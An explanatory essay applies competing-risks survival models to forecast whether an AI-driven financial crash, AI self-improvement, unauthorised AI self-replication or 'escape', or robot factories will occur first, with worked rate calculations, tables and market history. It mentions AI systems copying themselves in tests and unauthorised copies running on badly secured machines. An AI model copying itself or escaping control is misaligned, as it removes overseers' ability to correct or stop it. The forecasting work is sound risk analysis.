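The method starts from each route's hazard rate, *h*. If the rate for a crash is 0.15 a year, the chance of a crash on any one day is 0.15/365, or about 0.04 percent, provided there has been no crash yet. The chance over a whole year is about 14 percent, slightly below 15 because the first crash can happen on a given day only if there was none on the days before.

The chance that no route has arrived by time *t* is *S*(*t*). For two routes with constant rates,

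*S*(*t*) = *e*^(−(*h*₁ + *h*₂)*t*)

If the rates change, the exponent is minus the sum of both rates accumulated from the start to time *t*.

For route *k* to come first at a particular moment, nothing can have happened before then, and *k* has to arrive at that moment. Over a very short interval d*t*, the chance of this is *h*ₖ(*t*) × *S*(*t*) × d*t*. Adding up all the intervals gives

chance that route *k* comes first = ∫ *h*ₖ(*t*) × *S*(*t*) d*t*

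In an invented example, the rate is 0.15 a year for a crash and 0.02 for an escape. Then *S*(*t*) is *e*^(−0.17*t*), and the integral for the crash is 0.15/0.17, so the crash comes first 88 percent of the time. With constant rates, each route's chance of coming first is its share of the total rate. Over a limited period, there is also a chance that neither happens. Within five years, that chance is 43 percent, while the crash comes first with a probability of just over 50 percent and the escape with 7 percent.

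### A small rate that doubles every year

The result changes a lot if the escape rate grows. In a second invented case, the crash rate stays at 0.15 while the escape rate starts at 0.02 and doubles every year. The escape rate at time *t* is then 0.02 × 2^*t*, which accumulates to about 0.029 × (2^*t* − 1), so

*S*(*t*) = *e*^(−0.15*t* − 0.029(2^*t* − 1))

The integral has no simple solution, but a spreadsheet can add it up year by year.

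| Year | Neither has happened by the start of the year | Crash comes first, in this year | Escape comes first, in this year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 13.8% | 2.6% |
| 2 | 83.6% | 11.4% | 4.3% |
| 3 | 67.9% | 9.0% | 6.8% |
| 4 | 52.1% | 6.6% | 9.9% |
| 5 | 35.6% | 4.1% | 12.2% |
| 6 | 19.3% | 1.9% | 10.8% |
| 7 and later | 6.6% | 0.5% | 6.1% |
| **Total** | | **About 47%** | **About 53%** |

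The crash starts out 7.5 times as likely as the escape, but it comes first slightly less than half the time because the escape rate doubles every year. The escape rate overtakes the crash rate after almost three years, when there is still a better than even chance that neither has happened. Within the next three years, the crash has a 34 percent chance of coming first, and the escape has a 14 percent chance. If the escape rate doubled every two years instead, the crash would come first about 62 percent of the time overall.

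### Robot factories as a second stage

A constant rate is a poor model of when factories that build factories will arrive, because they probably need very advanced AI first. *Phase-type models for competing risks, with emphasis on identifiability issues* (Lindqvist, 2022) represents competing risks as movement through a chain of states, with a separate end state for each risk. In such a chain, the world would have to reach very advanced AI before it could reach factories that build factories.

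If the advanced AI arrives at a rate of 0.2 a year, and the factories follow at a rate of 0.1 a year once it exists, the average wait for the factories is 5 + 10 = 15 years. In a one-stage model with the same average wait, and so a rate of 1/15 a year, the factories have a 6.5 percent chance of arriving within one year and a 28 percent chance within five. In the two-stage model, the chances are 0.9 percent and 15 percent. The one-stage model therefore exaggerates the chance that robot factories come first, and it also allows them to arrive before the AI they depend on.

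### Routes that share a cause

The formula is still correct when the routes are linked, as long as each rate is the chance of that route arriving given that none has arrived yet. It fails when forecasters estimate each rate separately and treat the routes as independent.

The pace of AI progress is the most important shared cause of these disruptions. In this invented example, fast and slow progress are equally likely. Fast progress makes an escape more likely but disappoints fewer investors.

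| | Crash rate | Escape rate | Escape comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast progress | 0.05 | 0.30 | 86% |
| Slow progress | 0.15 | 0.02 | 12% |
| Correct average of the two cases | | | 49% |
| Wrong method, using average rates | 0.10 | 0.16 | 62% |

Using average rates gives the wrong answer because it leaves out evidence that arrives over time. If several years pass without an escape, progress is probably slow, and the escape rate is closer to 0.02 than to 0.16.

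A link between two routes can also matter before either has fully occurred. A partial fall in share prices or a pause in training can change the rates while any of the routes could still come first. A complete crash that delays self-improvement affects only which route comes second, because the crash has already come first.

### What a record of first events cannot reveal

More data would not necessarily reveal how the routes depend on each other. Tsiatis (1975), in *A Nonidentifiability Aspect of the Problem of Competing Risks*, considered experimental animals that could die of several causes. Researchers see when and from what each animal dies, but not when it would have died of the other causes. Tsiatis proved that for any such record, some model with independent causes fits perfectly, even if the true causes are strongly linked. A good fit is therefore not evidence that the causes are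 independent, although researchers had often treated it as such.

His example has two diseases. The chance that the first would kill an animal only after time *t*₁ and the second only after *t*₂ is

*e*^(−0.1*t*₁ − 0.2*t*₂ − *δt*₁*t*₂)

where *δ* sets how strongly the two are linked. If the first disease were the only danger, the chance of surviving it to time *t* would be *e*^(−0.1*t*), or 37 percent after ten years (Tsiatis leaves the unit of time open). But among animals that have survived both diseases so far, the first one kills at a rate of 0.1 + *δt*. An analyst who assumed independence would therefore calculate *e*^(−0.1*t* − *δt*²/2). After ten years, that is 14 percent if *δ* is 0.02 and only 0.2 percent if *δ* is 0.1. The analyst would have perfect data and make no arithmetical mistake.

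This matters less for predicting which route comes first than for predicting what happens if somebody prevents one of them. Bakoyannis, Zhang and Yiannoutsos (2020), in *Semiparametric regression and risk prediction with competing risks data*, list two basic quantities that can be estimated from such data: the rate of each cause among those still at risk, and the cumulative incidence, which is the chance that a particular cause has struck first by a given date. Estimating them doesn't require the causes to be independent. But a government that wants to know how long it would have before an escape if it prevented a crash needs the information that Tsiatis showed to be missing.

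Heckman and Honoré (1989), in *The identifiability of the competing risks model*, found conditions under which explanatory variables, such as patients' ages or treatments in medicine, overcome the problem. Forecasters of AI have only one world economy to observe, so they can't easily compare cases. Unlike Tsiatis's researchers, they can keep watching after a crash and see when an escape follows, but the crash may have changed the date of the escape.

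### How often markets fall and financial systems fail

Of the three disruptions, only a financial crash has happened often enough to give a historical rate. finanzen.at's *The S&P 500 Briefly Fell Into a Correction* (2026) counts 18 corrections in the S&P 500 since 1970, seven of which became bear markets. That is about one correction every three years and one bear market every eight. The rate depends on the index; the Nasdaq-100 had three corrections in 2026 alone.

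A serious event also requires a recession. By the usual dating, recessions accompanied five of the seven bear markets, all but those of 1987 and 2022. That is five in 57 years, or about 0.09 a year.

That rate includes every cause. In ABC News' *A 10% drop for the stock market is unnerving* (2026), the analyst Dan Ives compares the November fall to the corrections of March 2020 and April 2025, which followed a pandemic and new US tariffs. An estimate for AI should lower the rate to exclude such events and raise it to account for the large debts of data-centre builders.

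By early December, the chance that the November correction would become a bear market was probably lower than 7 in 18, or 39 percent, because the S&P 500 had regained more than half of its loss. The index closed at 7,401 on December 2, according to La Nación's *How major US stock indexes fared Wednesday 12/2/2026* (2026), and would have had to fall roughly 15 percent from there to enter a bear market.

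The frequency of systemic financial crises depends even more on what counts. There were 151 systemic banking crises worldwide between 1970 and 2017, or about three a year. If a crisis in any country counted, the financial route would almost always come first. A crisis in one particular country is much rarer. *Predictable Financial Crises* (Greenwood, Hanson and colleagues, 2022) puts the chance of one starting within three years at about 7 percent in normal times (2.4 percent a year) and 40 percent after a boom in both credit and asset prices.

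Advisor Perspectives' *Financial Crises Are Predictable* (2022) reports the study's finding that a boom in business credit and share prices comes with a 13 percent chance of a crisis within a year, compared with 4 percent on average. A 13 percent chance each year would add up to only 34 percent over three years, so the danger seems to increase slightly after the first year. The United States met the equivalent condition for household debt and house prices from 2002 to 2006, before its financial crisis began.

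It is unclear whether the 13 percent applies to the United States in 2026. Borrowing for data centres has grown extremely fast, but the study measures all business credit, only part of which goes to AI.

### The order of serious events

All three routes have already produced early signs, but the order of those signs depends on what counts as a crash. If any market correction counts, the financial sign came first, because corrections have happened regularly for more than a century. If only corrections driven by worries about AI count, the clearest case is November 2026, and the financial sign came last. FANUC's automated plant has run since 2001, AI systems had copied themselves in tests by 2025, and Claude was writing most of Anthropic's code before the November fall.

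The next table gives rates for serious events. The crash rate is based partly on history, and the others are judgements. All are averages for the next few years from December 2026, and they count events by when they start. The last column gives a range for each route's result. The upper end uses that route's highest rate and the lowest rates for the others, and the lower end uses its lowest rate and the highest rates for the others.

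| Route | Yearly rate (low, middle, high) | Chance of coming first at the middle rates | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-improvement | 0.3, 0.6, 1.2 | 59% | 26–88% |
| Self-replication | 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 | 29% | 6–63% |
| Crash | 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 | 10% | 3–33% |
| Robot factories | 0.01, 0.02, 0.05 | 2% | Under 1–10% |

Self-improvement is the most likely to come first because it is already close to the threshold. METR's estimate implies that AI made progress at Anthropic about 1.7 times as fast, so a modest, lasting gain beyond that would cross it. The middle rate gives an even chance of this within about 14 months. The low rate allows for the possibility that METR overestimated the speedup.

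Someone could already set an unauthorised copy loose by deliberately releasing an existing open-weight model on badly secured machines. No account published since Palisade's study in May 2026 describes such a copy. But seven months without a known case is very weak evidence, because even at a rate of five a year, the chance of seeing none would be about 5 percent. The rate is much lower than that because suitable machines are hard to find and few people have an obvious reason to release such a system.

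The middle rate for a crash is close to the historical 0.09, assuming that high AI debt roughly offsets leaving out crashes with other causes. The rate for robot factories excludes FANUC's plant because its product range is too narrow. If the plant counted, robot factories would have come first, in 2001.

### The order of society-wide disruptions

The next table omits robot factories because factories that build factories are modelled as a stage after self-improvement, so their chance of coming first is close to zero. The crash rates are for a systemic crisis in the United States.

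| Route | Yearly rate (low, middle, high) | Chance of coming first at the middle rates | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-improvement | 0.05, 0.16, 0.35 | 64% | 15–95% |
| Self-replication | 0.01, 0.06, 0.20 | 24% | 2–77% |
| Crash | 0.01, 0.03, 0.08 | 12% | 2–57% |

These percentages assume that one of the three eventually happens. At the middle rates, the chance that none happens within five years is 29 percent. It is 70 percent if all the rates are low and 4 percent if they are all high.

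Published forecasts give some support for the self-improvement rates. Jack Clark's 60 percent chance that an AI system will train its own successor by the end of 2028 corresponds to a rate of about 0.35 a year, and Metaculus's median forecast of October 2032 for general AI corresponds to about 0.11. The median expert surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute implies only about 0.03, but the institute thinks that expert is underestimating progress. General AI is also a different event from research without human researchers, so these forecasts provide only a rough scale.

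The middle rate for self-replication is 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06, based on the assumption that one in five unauthorised copies leads to a self-sustaining population. There is no good evidence for that assumption. The highest crash rate is below the 13 percent that follows a credit boom because the crisis would have to come from AI and because the largest borrowers could probably survive a long fall in revenue.

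### Which inputs change the order

A crash becomes the most likely serious event to come first if only events that harm people outside the AI companies count. Faster research harms nobody directly, and a single copy on a rented server may do nothing noticeable. If one unauthorised copy in five caused serious damage, harmful copies would arrive at a rate of 0.06, compared with 0.1 for the crash. Between those two, the crash would come first about 60 percent of the time.

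At the society-wide level, how fast the rates grow matters more than where they start. If the self-replication rate started at 0.06 and doubled every year while the other two stayed constant, self-replication would come first 58 percent of the time, self-improvement 36 percent and the crash 7 percent. If the self-improvement rate also doubled every year, self-improvement would lead again. The crash falls further behind in both cases because its rate is held constant, as nothing suggests that it doubles every year.

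The crash therefore has its best chance of coming first in the near future. A sharp slowdown in AI progress would make the crash much more likely to come first, because it would both disappoint investors and lower the rates of the other two routes.

### Published rankings and separate forecasts

Thomas (2026) ranks possible AI disasters in *Where will AI strike first?*, published in The Spectator. He calls a market meltdown, in which trading systems trained on the same data all sell at once, the frontrunner "for many robot doomsters". His other candidates are self-driving cars that all fail in the same way after a software update, a faked video that starts a war, and engineered viruses. He himself thinks the collapse of the film, television and video-game industries is much more likely than any of these. He considers it nearly certain and thinks it will probably happen before 2030.

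The list shows what worries people, but it gives no probabilities and leaves out self-replication, self-improvement and robot factories. It describes a kind of market meltdown that trading halts usually keep short, so the meltdown might be only an early sign. Thomas also reports estimates of the chance that AI ends in doomsday, which range from less than 1 percent (Yann LeCun, formerly of Meta) to about 99 percent (Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute). These estimates don't cover which disruption comes first.

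Most surveys and forecasts of AI capability, recessions and share prices cover one event at a time, and separate probabilities are little help in working out which event comes first. If forecasters give a crash a 40 percent chance by 2030 and an escape 30 percent, the chance that the crash comes first by then could be anywhere from 10 to 40 percent. It is 10 percent if every escape by then is followed by a crash by then, and 40 percent if an escape never comes before a crash. If the events are independent and have constant rates, it is 34 percent. A prediction market could avoid this problem by letting people bet on which event will come first by a certain date, with "none of them" as an option.

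### The objection of false precision

Critics can reasonably object that a figure such as 59 percent looks like a measurement but rests on guesses. The range around it, from 26 to 88 percent, is so wide that the last digit is meaningless. The range itself depends on the limits somebody chose for the rates, and the true rates could lie outside them. People also tend to repeat a number without its assumptions, so a minister may hear "10 percent for a crash" without learning that the figure applies to one definition of a crash and one meaning of "first".

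The best reply is that people who have to divide money between bank supervision and computer security make the same comparison anyway. If they only call a crash "likely" and an escape "possible", nobody can tell whether they disagree about the rates, the definitions or how fast the rates are growing. With numbers, readers can see where they disagree and later check the forecasts against events. This justifies using numbers in the calculation, but not reporting them to the nearest percent, so 59 percent is more fairly described as "somewhat more likely than not".

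A simple test of the ranking is to halve the leading route's rate, double its rival's and see whether the order changes. For serious events, self-improvement stays ahead of a crash (0.3 to 0.2) but falls behind self-replication (0.3 to 0.6). The same happens for society-wide disruptions, though self-improvement leads a crash only narrowly (0.08 to 0.06) and trails self-replication (0.08 to 0.12). Applying the test to self-replication and a crash at that level puts a crash ahead of self-replication (0.06 to 0.03).
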